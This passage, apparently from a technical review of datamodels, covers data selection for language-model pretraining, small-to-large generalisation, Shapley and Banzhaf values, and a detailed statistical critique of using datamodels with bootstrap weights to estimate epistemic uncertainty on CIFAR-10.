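| All 15 benchmarks | 38.3% | 36.3% | 38.3% |

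Overall, selecting the data improved results as much as doubling the compute. Nearly all of the gain was in reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories closest to SQuAD and Jeopardy. Selecting for only one task can reduce accuracy on others. Data chosen for LAMBADA alone led to lower accuracy on world knowledge than random data did.

The average loss on the target task is close to the quantity the datamodel was fitted to predict, but the selected training set is far from a random subset because it consists entirely of slices with extreme weights. Accuracy on the 15 benchmarks is less close to that quantity, since no datamodel predicted it. The results therefore show that the weights rank the data usefully, but not that the datamodel could have predicted the loss or accuracy from training on the selected data.

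### From small models to large ones

The larger models in *DsDm* were trained on data chosen with datamodel weights computed from models about a tenth of their size. This only makes sense if data affects small and large models in similar ways. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training distributions. Six were single sources, such as Wikipedia, and data selection methods produced the other four. They checked whether the distributions that gave small models a low loss on a test set did the same for the largest models.

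For models with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute than the largest ones, the small models' loss explained this much of the variance in the large models' loss:

| Test set | R² |
|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation) | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | 0.65 |

When the small models had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute, the correlation stayed high on four of the test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA. Accuracy was a poor predictor of where the small models would be useful. On HellaSwag, their accuracy was no better than guessing, but their losses correlated strongly with those of the large models. The correlation also held for most individual HellaSwag questions, but less well for individual SQuAD questions.

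Each R² comes from only ten training distributions, some of which differ enormously, so the high values do not show that small models can predict the effect of a subtle change in the data. Small and large models can also have different losses even when R² is near 1. On C4, the losses were around 5 for the small models and between 3 and 4 for the large ones. Converting between the two requires training at least a few large models.

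Khaddaj and colleagues also tested datamodel weights directly. They used TRAK to compute the weights on small image classifiers, then used those weights to predict the outputs of the largest classifier. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the weights came from networks a thousand times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the networks were even smaller than that. These scores are low to begin with, partly because of training randomness, so there was little accuracy to lose.

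Data selection was more sensitive to the small model's size. The benefit of selecting data for a 760-million-parameter language model started to shrink once the small model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's, although the selected data still beat random data at every size tried. The small and large models often rank datasets in nearly the same order, but the loss itself has to be measured again on the large model.

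### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Another common use of datamodels is to give each training example a value. Shapley and Banzhaf values, both from game theory, do this by averaging an example's marginal contribution. If F(A) is the average output after training on the set A, the marginal contribution of example i is

F(A with i added) − F(A)

and it generally depends on A. The Banzhaf value averages it over all subsets of the other examples, with each subset equally likely. The Shapley value averages it over all orders in which the examples could arrive, with A being the examples that came before i. This gives every subset size equal weight, whereas most of the subsets in the Banzhaf average contain close to half of the examples.

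In a linear datamodel, adding example i to a training subset A changes the prediction by θᵢ, regardless of which other examples A contains. The Shapley and Banzhaf values of example i are averages of this change over subsets, so for the datamodel both equal θᵢ and need no further computation. The values for the real training process can differ, because the datamodel only approximates it.

Suppose that F is 1 if three particular examples are all present and 0 otherwise, and that each example is included independently with probability α. Adding one of the three changes F only if the other two are present, so its weight in the best linear datamodel is α². At α = 0.5, the weight is 0.25, which equals the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value is the average of α² over all α from 0 to 1, or 1/3. The three Shapley values therefore add up to 1, the full effect of having all three examples, while the three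 weights at α = 0.5 add up to 0.75.

When each training example is included independently with probability α = 0.5, the best linear datamodel has weights equal to the true Banzhaf values, even if there are strong interactions between examples. Shapley values are always the average of such weights over all values of α, as Ilyas and colleagues point out. A datamodel fitted at α = 0.5 therefore estimates something very close to the Banzhaf values, apart from the lasso's shrinkage and a common shift in the weights caused by using subsets of a fixed size. Its weights are further from the Shapley values unless interactions are weak, and combining datamodels fitted at several values of α would give a better estimate of those.

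Heidari and colleagues compared the accuracy of Banzhaf and Shapley value estimates for a language model fine-tuned to classify news articles. With 128 observed training subsets, the linear datamodel's median relative error was 0.17 for Banzhaf values and 0.36 for Shapley values. The best tensor network, a more flexible surrogate, reduced these errors only slightly, to 0.16 and 0.33. Shapley values may be harder to estimate because they depend heavily on very small and very large subsets, which are rare in a random sample.

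Game theory also defines interaction values, which measure how much the contribution of one example depends on another. A linear datamodel can't estimate these because it sets them all to zero. In a small experiment with eight training groups, Heidari and colleagues retrained on all 256 subsets to compute the exact values. A tensor network fitted to 64 of the subsets had the lowest average error for Shapley values and for interactions between two or three groups.

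## The mathematics of querying a datamodel with random weightings

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by randomly reweighting the training data, to imitate collecting a new sample, and retraining the model each time. A datamodel replaces each training run with a weighted sum, whose variance under random weights has an exact formula.

### Two theorems about mutual information

Jain and Bates start from the Bayesian version of MI, in which the models come from a posterior over the network's parameters. Their first theorem concerns large training sets, where

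MI ≈ ½ Σ_k Var(p_k)/p_k

Here Var(p_k) is the posterior variance of the predicted probability of class k, and p_k is the true probability. MI shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the error of the approximation shrinks faster. The formula uses natural logarithms, so MI is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The proof expands the entropy of each model's prediction around the average prediction. The first-order terms average to zero. In the second-order terms, the factor of 1/2 comes from the Taylor expansion, and the division by p_k comes from the second derivative of entropy with respect to p_k, which is −1/p_k. The third-order terms are negligible for large n.

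For the earlier pair of models, which gave class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04. The approximation gives ½(0.04/0.7 + 0.04/0.3) ≈ 0.095 nats, or 0.137 bits, compared with the exact value of 0.147 bits. For probabilities of 1.0 and 0.4, it gives 0.309 bits, compared with an exact value of 0.396 bits, so it becomes less accurate as the models' probabilities grow further apart.

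With two classes, the formula simplifies to ½Var(p)/(p(1 − p)), so the same variance contributes more when p is near 0 or 1. For example, a standard deviation of 0.02 in the predicted probability contributes 0.0008 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.0042 nats at p = 0.95.

The theorem assumes that some parameter setting gives the true class probabilities for every input. It also assumes that enough data would identify this setting, that the predictions vary smoothly around it, and that the prior does not rule it out. The posterior is then approximately normal around the true parameters, with a variance proportional to 1/n. A further condition on the moments of the predictions ensures that their averages and variances also converge.

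The second theorem replaces the posterior with the bootstrap. Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of the Bayesian MI to the bootstrap MI converges to 1 as n grows, whether the bootstrap weights are multinomial counts (from drawing n examples with replacement) or Dirichlet. The proof also requires each fit to come close to maximising the weighted likelihood, and the model to be simple enough for averages over the data to converge for all parameter settings at once.

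Jain and Bates illustrate the result with a logistic regression on a single feature, comparing 100 draws from the posterior with 100 bootstrap fits. The theorem's assumptions hold in this example, and the two MI estimates agree closely. Neural networks violate several of these assumptions. Swapping two hidden units changes a network's parameters without changing its predictions, so no amount of data could identify one true setting. The theory also assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as n grows, but image classifiers often have more parameters than training images. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and identifiability are doubtful for deep networks, and that the theorem may be uninformative for small datasets.

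### The bootstrap algorithm

To estimate MI for a target example, their algorithm repeats the first three steps B times:

1. Draw Dirichlet weights ξ₁, …, ξₙ, with all sets of positive weights that sum to one equally likely.
2. Train a model to maximise Σ ξᵢ log p(correct label of example i), the weighted log-likelihood.
3. Record the model's class probabilities on the target.
4. Apply the MI formula to the B predictions.

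The second theorem is about models that maximise a weighted likelihood. A datamodel only approximates the outputs of such models, so the theorem does not cover the version that uses a datamodel's predictions in place of trained models.

### The variance of the predicted margin

We can calculate the spread of the predicted margins without drawing any weights. The derivation below uses elementary algebra and does not appear in Jain and Bates's paper. It requires only that the random weights' distribution be symmetric across training examples and that their total, T, be the same in every draw.

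Let v be the variance of one weight and c the covariance between any two. The total never varies, so its variance, nv + n(n − 1)c, must be zero. This gives c = −v/(n − 1), which is negative because when one example gets more weight, the others must get slightly less on average.

The variance of the predicted margin θ₀ + Σ θᵢwᵢ is

v Σ θᵢ² + c [(Σ θᵢ)² − Σ θᵢ²]

Substituting for c and collecting terms gives

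Var(predicted margin) = v · n/(n − 1) · V, where V = Σ(θᵢ − θ̄)²

and θ̄ is the mean of the datamodel's weights. The mean predicted margin is θ₀ + Tθ̄.

The earlier example with four training examples had θ₀ = 0.5 and weights of 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.3, so V = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.18. The table gives the formula for each of four kinds of random weighting and its result for this example.

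| Random weights | Total T | Variance of predicted margin | Example: mean | Example: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets of size αn | αn | α(1 − α) · n/(n − 1) · V | 1.1 (α = 0.5) | 0.393 |
| Multinomial counts | n | V | 1.7 | 1.18 |
| Dirichlet, scaled to total n | n | n/(n + 1) · V | 1.7 | 0.944 |
| Dirichlet, unscaled | 1 | V/(n(n + 1)) | 0.8 | 0.059 |

We can check the first row against the outputs listed earlier for the six two-example subsets, which have a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 2.36/6 ≈ 0.393.

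Simulating the margins only adds noise to this answer. If the margins are roughly normal, a variance estimated from 100 random weightings would typically be off by about 14%, whereas V can be computed in a single pass over the datamodel's weights.

For a given training set, each weighting scheme multiplies V by a constant that depends on the scheme but not on the target example, so ranking targets by the variance of their predicted margins gives the same order under every scheme in the table. The choice between multinomial and Dirichlet weights matters when training a network, but for a linear datamodel of CIFAR-10 it changes the variance by only one part in 50,000.

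Adding the same constant to every weight doesn't change V either, so the undetermined common shift has no effect on it.

### The same quantity in older statistics

V is closely related to the infinitesimal jackknife, a method from the 1970s that estimates the variance of a statistic from its response to a tiny change in each example's weight. Suppose θᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to example i's weight when all the examples have weight 1. Moving a small share of the total weight onto example i then changes the output at a rate of n(θᵢ − θ̄). The infinitesimal jackknife estimate of the variance is the sum of the squares of these rates divided by n², which equals V.

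Peng, Mentch and Stefanski (2021), in *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, prove a result even closer to datamodels. They regress the outputs of models fitted to bootstrap samples on the number of times each example appears in each sample. If the regression includes every possible bootstrap sample, the variance of the fitted values equals the infinitesimal jackknife estimate for the average of the bootstrapped outputs. This is the calculation that gives V, applied to a regression on multinomial counts instead of subsets.

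The result shows that V, the variance of a surrogate's predictions, can also estimate how much the averaged prediction would change if someone collected a new dataset. This mainly requires the averaged prediction to be close to a sum of separate contributions from the examples. Peng and colleagues show that the method works for a sample mean and, in large samples, for a sample variance. For the maximum of a uniform sample, which depends on a few extreme points, it gives only about a quarter of the true variance, however large the sample.

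A linear datamodel's V has the same weakness, because it leaves out variation from interactions. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (Wager, Hastie and Efron, 2013) compares the infinitesimal jackknife with the ordinary jackknife, which leaves out one example at a time. On average, the infinitesimal version omits the variance due to interactions, while the ordinary version counts the part due to pairs twice and the part due to triples three times. On a prostate cancer dataset, the two estimates were 0.067 and 0.093, respectively. The gap roughly indicates how much interactions can matter, even for a simple model.

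### From the margin to mutual information

Turning the variance of the margin into MI takes one more approximation. Let p be the sigmoid of the mean predicted margin and s² the variance of the predicted margins. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so for small s² the variance of the probability is about [p(1 − p)]²s². Substituting this into the two-class formula gives

MI ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · s² nats

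For a mean margin of 2 and a variance of 0.25, p = 0.881 and p(1 − p) = 0.105, so the MI is about 0.013 nats. Two equally likely margins of 1.5 and 2.5 have this mean and variance, and their exact MI is also 0.013.

The approximation fails when the margins vary widely. For two equally likely margins of −2 and 2, it gives 0.50 nats, but the exact value is 0.33. With a large enough variance, it exceeds the two-class maximum of 0.69 nats. Averaging over a normal distribution with the same mean and variance fixes this and still avoids simulating the n weights. The predicted margins are close to normal when many training examples contribute. If one example has most of the influence, Dirichlet weights produce a skewed distribution, because each weight is usually small and occasionally very large.

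MI depends on the mean margin as well as on V, through the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. Two targets with the same V could therefore have MI estimates that differ by a factor of several hundred. A ranking by MI may largely reflect how confident the average prediction is, and V to a lesser extent.

### The total weight

The total weight in the bootstrap algorithm does not matter when a real model is trained by exact maximisation, as the theorems assume. Doubling every ξᵢ doubles the weighted log-likelihood for every parameter setting, so the same setting maximises it. The total may matter if the training method penalises large parameters or stops early.

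A linear datamodel's prediction, in contrast, depends directly on the total weight. Doubling every weight doubles the standard deviation of the predicted margin and moves its mean by Tθ̄. The algorithm's Dirichlet weights sum to one, so a CIFAR-10 datamodel given those weights directly would predict the margin for a training set with the total weight of a single image. The standard deviation would be √V/50,000, and the MI would be almost zero for every target.

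Scaling the random weights to a total of n, to match the full training set, takes the datamodel outside the range where its mean prediction is known. Fitting on subsets of one size, αn, leaves a common shift c in the datamodel's coefficients undetermined, and this shift changes the mean prediction at total T by (T − αn)c. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, a tiny shift raised the full-data margin by 2.5. An increase of that size would take a target's mean margin from 2 to 4.5 and, with a variance of 0.25, reduce its estimated MI from 0.013 to 0.0014 nats. Each target has its own datamodel and its own undetermined shift, so the ranking of targets by MI could change too.

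A total of αn avoids this problem because the shift cancels. It may also give a better estimate of the variance, as comparing random halves with the bootstrap shows. If every example in a random half has a weight of 2 instead of 1, the total is n, and exact maximisation gives the same model as before. The weights are then 0 or 2, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Multinomial counts and scaled Dirichlet weights also have a mean of 1 and a variance very close to 1.

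If the average output of real training depends smoothly on the weights, then by the same algebra as before, its variance depends on the random weights only through v, to a first approximation. The effect of the reweighting on its mean also depends only on v, to second order. Bootstrapped networks should therefore have about the same mean and variance as networks trained on random halves. If a datamodel fitted at α = 0.5 describes those halves well, their variance is V/4. Scaling Dirichlet weights to a total of n/2 also gives V/4, but scaling them to n gives V, which is four times too large. For other values of α, the same reasoning gives a bootstrap variance of α²V, which matches Dirichlet weights with a total of αn.

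Some evidence supports this argument. On CIFAR-10, Jain and Bates's bootstrapped networks averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 83% for networks trained on the unweighted data. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained a different network on random halves of the training set. A linear datamodel queried with weights that sum to n would not predict this drop, because its average prediction over random weightings equals its prediction for the full training set.

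Other evidence fits less well with the idea that only relative weights matter. If that were true, removing one image from the full set should change the margin by about half the difference between that image's datamodel weight at α = 0.5 and the mean weight. In the unlearning experiments, the best factor was about 0.9 rather than 0.5, although the lasso's shrinkage may account for part of the difference. Real training may also depend on the amount of data in ways that exact maximisation does not. For example, a network that makes a fixed number of passes through its data takes half as many steps on half the images.

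The choice of total does not affect a ranking by V, but it changes the size of any MI estimate. Comparing that estimate with an ensemble's MI in nats therefore requires justifying the total.

### How errors in the weights affect V

V is a sum of squares, so errors in the datamodel's weights don't cancel out as they might in a predicted margin. The L1 penalty lowers V by shrinking the weights, while noise in the retrained outputs raises V by adding error to them.

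The penalty makes the estimate of V too small. The strongest penalty tried for CIFAR-10 test images moves each weight about 0.02 towards zero. Suppose that 250 training images have true weights of 0.05, another 250 have −0.05, and the rest have zero. The true V is 500 × 0.05² = 1.25. After shrinkage the nonzero weights are ±0.03, and the estimate is 0.45. If another 10,000 images had weights of ±0.01, split evenly, they would add 1.0 to the true V but nothing to the estimate, because the penalty would shrink their weights to zero. These small effects might barely change a ranking of the most influential images, but they would account for almost half of the true variance.

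Shrinkage also differs between targets, because each has its own λ, and noisier outputs generally need a larger one. V may therefore be underestimated most for the targets whose margins vary most between seeds. These are often the targets on which ensemble members disagree.

Noise, by contrast, increases V. Even if every true weight were zero, the estimated weights would vary around zero, so the sum of their squares would be positive. With unpenalized least squares and α = 0.5, each weight has an error variance of about 4σ²/(m − n), where σ² is the variance of a single network's margin around the best weighted sum. With m = 300,000 networks and n = 50,000 weights, the errors add about 0.8σ² to V.

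This noise can be a large share of the total. For the typical CIFAR-10 image in the study by Vary and colleagues, training randomness produced 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset. If the variance between subsets is 1 and there are no interactions, the true V is 4. The noise adds 0.8 × 3.43 ≈ 2.7, making the estimate about 69% too high.

Wager and colleagues found the same bias in the infinitesimal jackknife for bagging, which averages the predictions of models fitted to bootstrap samples. With B models, the estimate is too high by about n/B times the variance of a single model's prediction, and they recommend subtracting this amount. To make the bias small enough, B must grow in proportion to n^1.5 without the correction, but only n with it. In an example with 164 patients and 500 bootstrap fits, the uncorrected ordinary jackknife was too high by a factor of about two. *Enhancing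 Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging* (2026) notes that most results on a finite number of models still concern this simulation error, while the theory that justifies normal confidence intervals mainly covers an idealised infinite ensemble.

Their analysis also shows how training randomness affects V. Random forests add their own randomness to each tree, much as a seed does for a network. This randomness is unrelated to which examples are in the sample, so it has no effect on the infinitesimal jackknife with unlimited models, but it increases the upward bias when the number of models is finite. The V of an overfitted datamodel could therefore track the disagreement between seeds, but only because the seeds had added noise to the datamodel's weights.

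There are two ways to remove the noise without the lasso. One is to split the retrained networks into two groups, fit a least-squares datamodel to each, and add up the products (θᵢ − θ̄)(θᵢ′ − θ̄′), where the primes mark the second datamodel. The errors in the two fits are independent, so they cancel on average and the sum is an unbiased estimate of V. Each group must contain more networks than the datamodel has weights.

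The other way to estimate V is to use the method of Vary and colleagues to find the noise-corrected variance of the average margin between subsets, then divide it by α(1 − α). This estimate also includes the variance from interactions, so it is an upper limit on the V of the best linear datamodel. This approach requires training far fewer networks because it doesn't estimate individual weights, but it can't identify the training examples responsible for the variance.

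### Fractional weights and weights above one

A datamodel fitted to subsets provides no direct evidence about weights other than 0 and 1, even if its coefficients are perfect. On subsets, each wᵢ is 0 or 1, so wᵢ, its square and its square root are all equal. A datamodel that used √wᵢ in place of wᵢ would fit the retrained networks equally well. But at a weight of 0.25 it would predict half of the example's full effect instead of a quarter, and at a weight of 4 it would predict twice the effect instead of four times.

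Bootstrap weights often fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Dirichlet weights that sum to n are each approximately exponential with mean 1. About 37% of them are above 1, about 10% are below 0.1, and the largest of 50,000 is typically around 11. If they sum to n/2 instead, only about 14% are above 1, which is another reason to prefer that total for a datamodel fitted at α = 0.5. Multinomial counts are whole numbers, but about 26% of them are above 1.

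Neural networks may respond very nonlinearly to such weights. A network that can fit all of its training data may learn an example with a weight of 0.1 almost as completely as one with a weight of 1. In the extreme case where any positive weight counts as full presence, Dirichlet weights, which are all positive, would have no effect on the trained network, and the true variance would be zero. Multinomial counts would affect the network only by leaving some examples out. If the datamodel's weights average zero and there are no interactions, the variance from multinomial counts would be about 0.23V, because each example is present with probability 0.63 and 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.23. A datamodel queried with random weights that sum to n would give a variance of V in both cases.

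A datamodel is harder to query with Dirichlet weights because they keep every example in the training set, and the datamodel was fit only to training runs with some examples missing.

A more direct approach is to fit the datamodel to the kind of weights it will later receive, by training each network on a random Dirichlet weighting and regressing its margin on those weights. This takes as many training runs as before. The regression would find the best weighted sum for Dirichlet weights, even if the true response is nonlinear, and its errors on new weightings would show how much that sum leaves out. The common shift would still be undetermined, but it would no longer affect the predictions, because the weights in every query would have the same total as those used in the fit.

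## The experiment that estimated epistemic uncertainty from datamodels

In an appendix experiment, Jain and Bates took the datamodels that Ilyas and colleagues had published for CIFAR-10 and queried them with Dirichlet weights. They retrained nothing to get these estimates. For each test image, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw 100 sets of Dirichlet weights, with one weight per training image.
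2. For each set, multiply every training image's random weight by its datamodel weight, add up the products, and add the constant. The result is a predicted margin.
3. Convert each margin to a probability of the true class with the sigmoid function.
4. Apply the MI formula to the 100 probabilities, treating the problem as having two classes.

For example, with only three draws and predicted margins of 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities would be 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and the MI would be about 0.05 bits.

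Jain and Bates do not state what the random weights summed to. They probably rescaled the weights to a total other than one, because a total of one would have made every MI almost zero, and they describe their estimates only as lower than the estimates used for comparison. As explained above, the total affects the size of the estimates and possibly the ranking of the images.

### Monte Carlo dropout

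The comparison scores came from Monte Carlo dropout, which gets many different predictions from a single trained network. Dropout is a training technique that sets the outputs of randomly chosen units in the network to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. The dropout rate is the probability that a given unit is zeroed. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, and the network then gives the same prediction every time.

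Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on at prediction time. Each pass of the same image through the network zeroes a different random set of units and gives a somewhat different prediction. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that these passes can be treated as approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior over the network's parameters. *OFAL* (2025), a paper on choosing which examples to label, applies the ensemble formula for mutual information (MI) to these passes instead of to separately trained networks. If the network has learned the image well, the passes should give similar outputs and the MI should be low.

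Jain and Bates trained a ResNet-9 with a dropout rate of 0.5 and otherwise the same training settings as the networks used to fit the datamodels. They computed its MI over all ten classes.

### The result and the ten-class explanation

Jain and Bates report a high rank correlation and a moderate Pearson correlation between the datamodel and dropout estimates across CIFAR-10 test images. The datamodel estimates were consistently lower.

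A high rank correlation with a lower Pearson correlation means that the two scores put the images in a similar order but are not proportional. This is likely with MI, which can be close to zero for confident predictions and hundreds of times larger for uncertain ones, so a few uncertain images can dominate a Pearson correlation. The two scores also have different maximum values, 1 bit for two classes and about 3.3 bits for ten.

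Jain and Bates suggest that the datamodel estimates may be lower because they reduce ten classes to two. The published datamodels predict only the margin, and taking the sigmoid of the margin treats classification as a choice between the true class and the strongest wrong class. They acknowledge that this isn't equivalent to the ten-class calculation and call it the best they could do with the existing datamodels.

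To check when this explanation works, suppose all nine wrong classes tie and only the true class's logit varies, with a small variance s². By the approximation from Jain and Bates's first theorem, MI is about ½p(1 − p)s² in both the two-class and ten-class calculations, but p, the probability of the true class, differs between them.

| Margin | p, two classes | p, ten classes | p(1 − p), two classes | p(1 − p), ten classes |
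|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.018 | 0.12 |

At a margin of 4, the reduction makes the MI about seven times too small. Below a margin of 1.1, it makes the MI too large. A nine-way tie is an extreme case, but it suggests that the explanation is plausible for the many test images with large margins and less plausible for the hardest ones. If the estimate is still lower for the hardest images, it needs another explanation.

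The datamodel estimates could be too low, because the datamodel's spread leaves out training randomness and the lasso shrinks the weights. The dropout estimates could also be too high, since their size depends on the dropout rate, a design choice. A higher rate zeroes more units and generally scatters the predictions more. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show which of them is wrong, or by how much.

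### Dropout as the reference

Jain and Bates want to approximate the Bayesian MI. Their datamodel score approximates a retrained bootstrap, which their second theorem connects to the posterior under assumptions that are doubtful for neural networks. Dropout approximates the posterior by a different method. Agreement between the datamodel score and dropout doesn't test whether the datamodel reproduces what reweighted retraining would have given, which is the most important question here.

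The two scores also measure scatter from different sources. The dropout passes all use the same trained parameters, so the training data and seed do not change between them. The datamodel calculation varies only the data weights.

Dropout estimates are not fully reproducible either. *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength* (2021) measured how well the estimates from two independently trained dropout networks agree. On a film-rating task, with ten passes per network, the correlation was 0.37 at one dropout rate and 0.62 at another. More passes tended to raise the correlation. Networks agreed less the further apart their dropout rates were, and the rate that gave the best agreement varied between datasets.

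This unreliability in the dropout networks' scores could partly explain why the datamodel's scores had only a "moderate" Pearson correlation with them. Suppose two dropout networks give scores with a Pearson correlation of 0.6, and their disagreement is pure noise. A score that captured everything the two have in common would still have a correlation of only √0.6 ≈ 0.77 with either one. Training several dropout networks and averaging their scores would reduce this noise.

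In another experiment, Jain and Bates used MI for active learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks the unlabelled example that a person should label next. They started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and a pool of 40,000 unlabelled ones, and added up to 300 labels one at a time. Choosing the digit with the highest MI worked about equally well whether the MI came from 100 dropout passes, five bootstrapped networks or a deep ensemble of five, and all three did much better than choosing at random. Dropout is therefore a reasonable substitute for retraining when the aim is to pick useful digits, though that is a much looser requirement than estimating each image's MI correctly.

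A score could do well on such tasks without measuring epistemic uncertainty accurately, or do badly despite measuring it well. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out that the optimal strategies for active learning and for detecting inputs unlike the training data differ from the scores researchers commonly use for epistemic uncertainty.

A set of ResNet-9 networks retrained with Dirichlet weights would be the more direct reference. Jain and Bates retrained bootstrapped networks on CIFAR-10 in a separate experiment, but they used a ResNet-18 and did not compare those networks with the datamodels. With retrained ResNet-9 networks, one could compute three scores for each image: MI from all ten probabilities, MI from the margins alone, and MI from margins averaged over several seeds for each weighting. The difference between the first two would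 show the effect of reducing ten classes to two, and the difference between the second and third would show the effect of training randomness. Any difference between the third score and the datamodel's score would come from the datamodel itself.

A deep ensemble would be another, more familiar option, but it would not supply the true uncertainty. Dern et al. (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, conclude that when models have more parameters than they need to fit their data, the variance among ensemble members measures the expected effect of making the model larger, not uncertainty in any conventional sense.

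### Whether the mean margin explains the ranking

MI depends strongly on how confident the average prediction is, which is a more serious problem for the rank correlation than the choice of reference. Any two methods that agree on which images are easy will tend to agree on the MI ranking, even if they disagree completely about the spread.

The following made-up example has five images. The datamodel and the dropout network give the same mean margin for each image, but the variance of the margin rises down the table for the datamodel and falls for dropout. For simplicity, both MI values use the two-class approximation ½p(1 − p)s².

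| Mean margin | Variance, datamodel | Variance, dropout | MI, datamodel (thousandths of a nat) | MI, dropout (thousandths of a nat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 12.5 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.034 |

The rank correlation is −1 between the two variances and +1 between the two MI scores. The datamodel's MI is also lower for every image. So this example reproduces two of the three reported findings, even though the datamodel ranks the images by variance in exactly the reverse order.

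Real CIFAR-10 scores may not behave like this, but there is evidence that different uncertainty scores on this dataset are strongly correlated. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which are supposed to measure different things. For SWAG, a method that approximates a posterior using the parameters a network passes through during training, the two estimates had a rank correlation above 0.99 across CIFAR-10 images. Some correlation is unavoidable, because images that people find ambiguous also tend to be hard for networks to learn. But when the benchmark instead measured aleatoric uncertainty by the split in human annotators' votes, the correlation with estimated epistemic uncertainty was at most 0.39. Since scores for different quantities can rank images almost identically, a high rank correlation between two scores for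 the same quantity is weak evidence that either one measures it.

The dependence on the margin is reasonable, because MI should be small when every plausible model is confident in the same class. But capturing this dependence doesn't require 100 random weightings, since the average prediction alone might rank the images just as well.

The control for this is simple:

1. For each image, compute the entropy of the sigmoid of the datamodel's mean prediction. This uses no spread at all.
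2. Measure its rank correlation with the dropout MI. If it is as high as the datamodel MI's correlation, the random weightings have added nothing to the ranking.
3. Group the images into narrow bands by the size of their mean margin. Within each band, compare the datamodel's V with the variance of the dropout network's margins.

A partial correlation can do the third step in one calculation. It measures how far two scores agree once their shared dependence on a third quantity is removed:

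r(A, B given C) = (r_AB − r_AC · r_BC)/√((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

Let A be the datamodel MI, B the dropout MI and C the size of the mean margin, all converted to ranks. A correlation of 0.90 between A and B doesn't by itself show whether the datamodel has captured something beyond difficulty. If A and B each have a correlation of −0.80 with C, their partial correlation controlling for C is 0.72, and the datamodel has captured something beyond difficulty. If their correlations with C are −0.95 and −0.94, the partial correlation is only 0.07.

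This control does not require retraining the large pool, because the mean prediction and V come from the published datamodels and the dropout variances come from one extra network. Jain and Bates do not report such a control, so their result does not show that the spread of a datamodel's predictions contains information about uncertainty.

### A score that needs the right answer

Computing a correct-class margin requires knowing the true class. CIFAR-10 test images are labeled, but in practice people mostly want uncertainty estimates for inputs whose labels they don't know. Active learning, for example, uses these estimates to choose which unlabeled inputs to label. A dropout network or an ensemble can estimate mutual information (MI) without the label.

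The label also affects what the score can detect. Suppose a picture shows a frog, and two networks both get it wrong:

| | Cat logit | Dog logit | Frog logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −5 |
| Network 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

If the other classes have negligible probability, the MI from the full predictions is 0.72 bits, because the networks strongly disagree about whether the animal is a cat or a dog. But both margins are −5, so an MI computed from the margins is zero. Even a datamodel that predicted every network's margin perfectly would not reveal the disagreement.

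Fitting a datamodel to each class logit, as Georgiev and colleagues did for unlearning, would solve both problems. One could draw a random weighting, predict all ten logits from it, and apply the softmax function without knowing the label. With the published CIFAR-10 logits, this would take only ten regressions per image. Those logits cover only CIFAR-10's own 60,000 images, so a datamodel for any other image would require access to the retrained networks or training a new pool of networks.

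### The ensemble behind the datamodel

The networks that Ilyas and colleagues retrained to fit the datamodels already form a very large ensemble, so one can measure their disagreement on an image directly. One can convert the logits of, say, 100 networks from the half-size pool to probabilities and apply the MI formula. This method uses all ten classes and requires neither a label nor the assumption that training examples have additive effects.

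Although each network in this pool trained on only half of the data, the earlier comparison of random halves with the bootstrap suggests that these networks should have about the same spread as bootstrapped ones. The direct estimate also includes training randomness, as an ordinary bootstrap does. The datamodel's estimate is an attempt to recover a spread from a linear formula for the average margin, fitted to the same networks.

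Datamodels compare just as badly on compute for anyone who has not already trained the networks. Training the half-size pool took about 59 GPU-days, at 17 seconds per network. If a network trained on all the data takes twice as long, 100 bootstrapped networks would take 3,400 seconds, or just under one GPU-hour, about 1,500 times less than the pool. Those networks would cover every test image, and later inputs too if they were kept. A single dropout network would need even less compute. Fitting datamodels only to estimate uncertainty would therefore make little sense.

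### What the surrogate still offers

Ilyas and colleagues had already fitted datamodels to study how predictions depend on training data, so Jain and Bates could reuse them with almost no computation. For one image, 100 random weightings of 50,000 training images require about five million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

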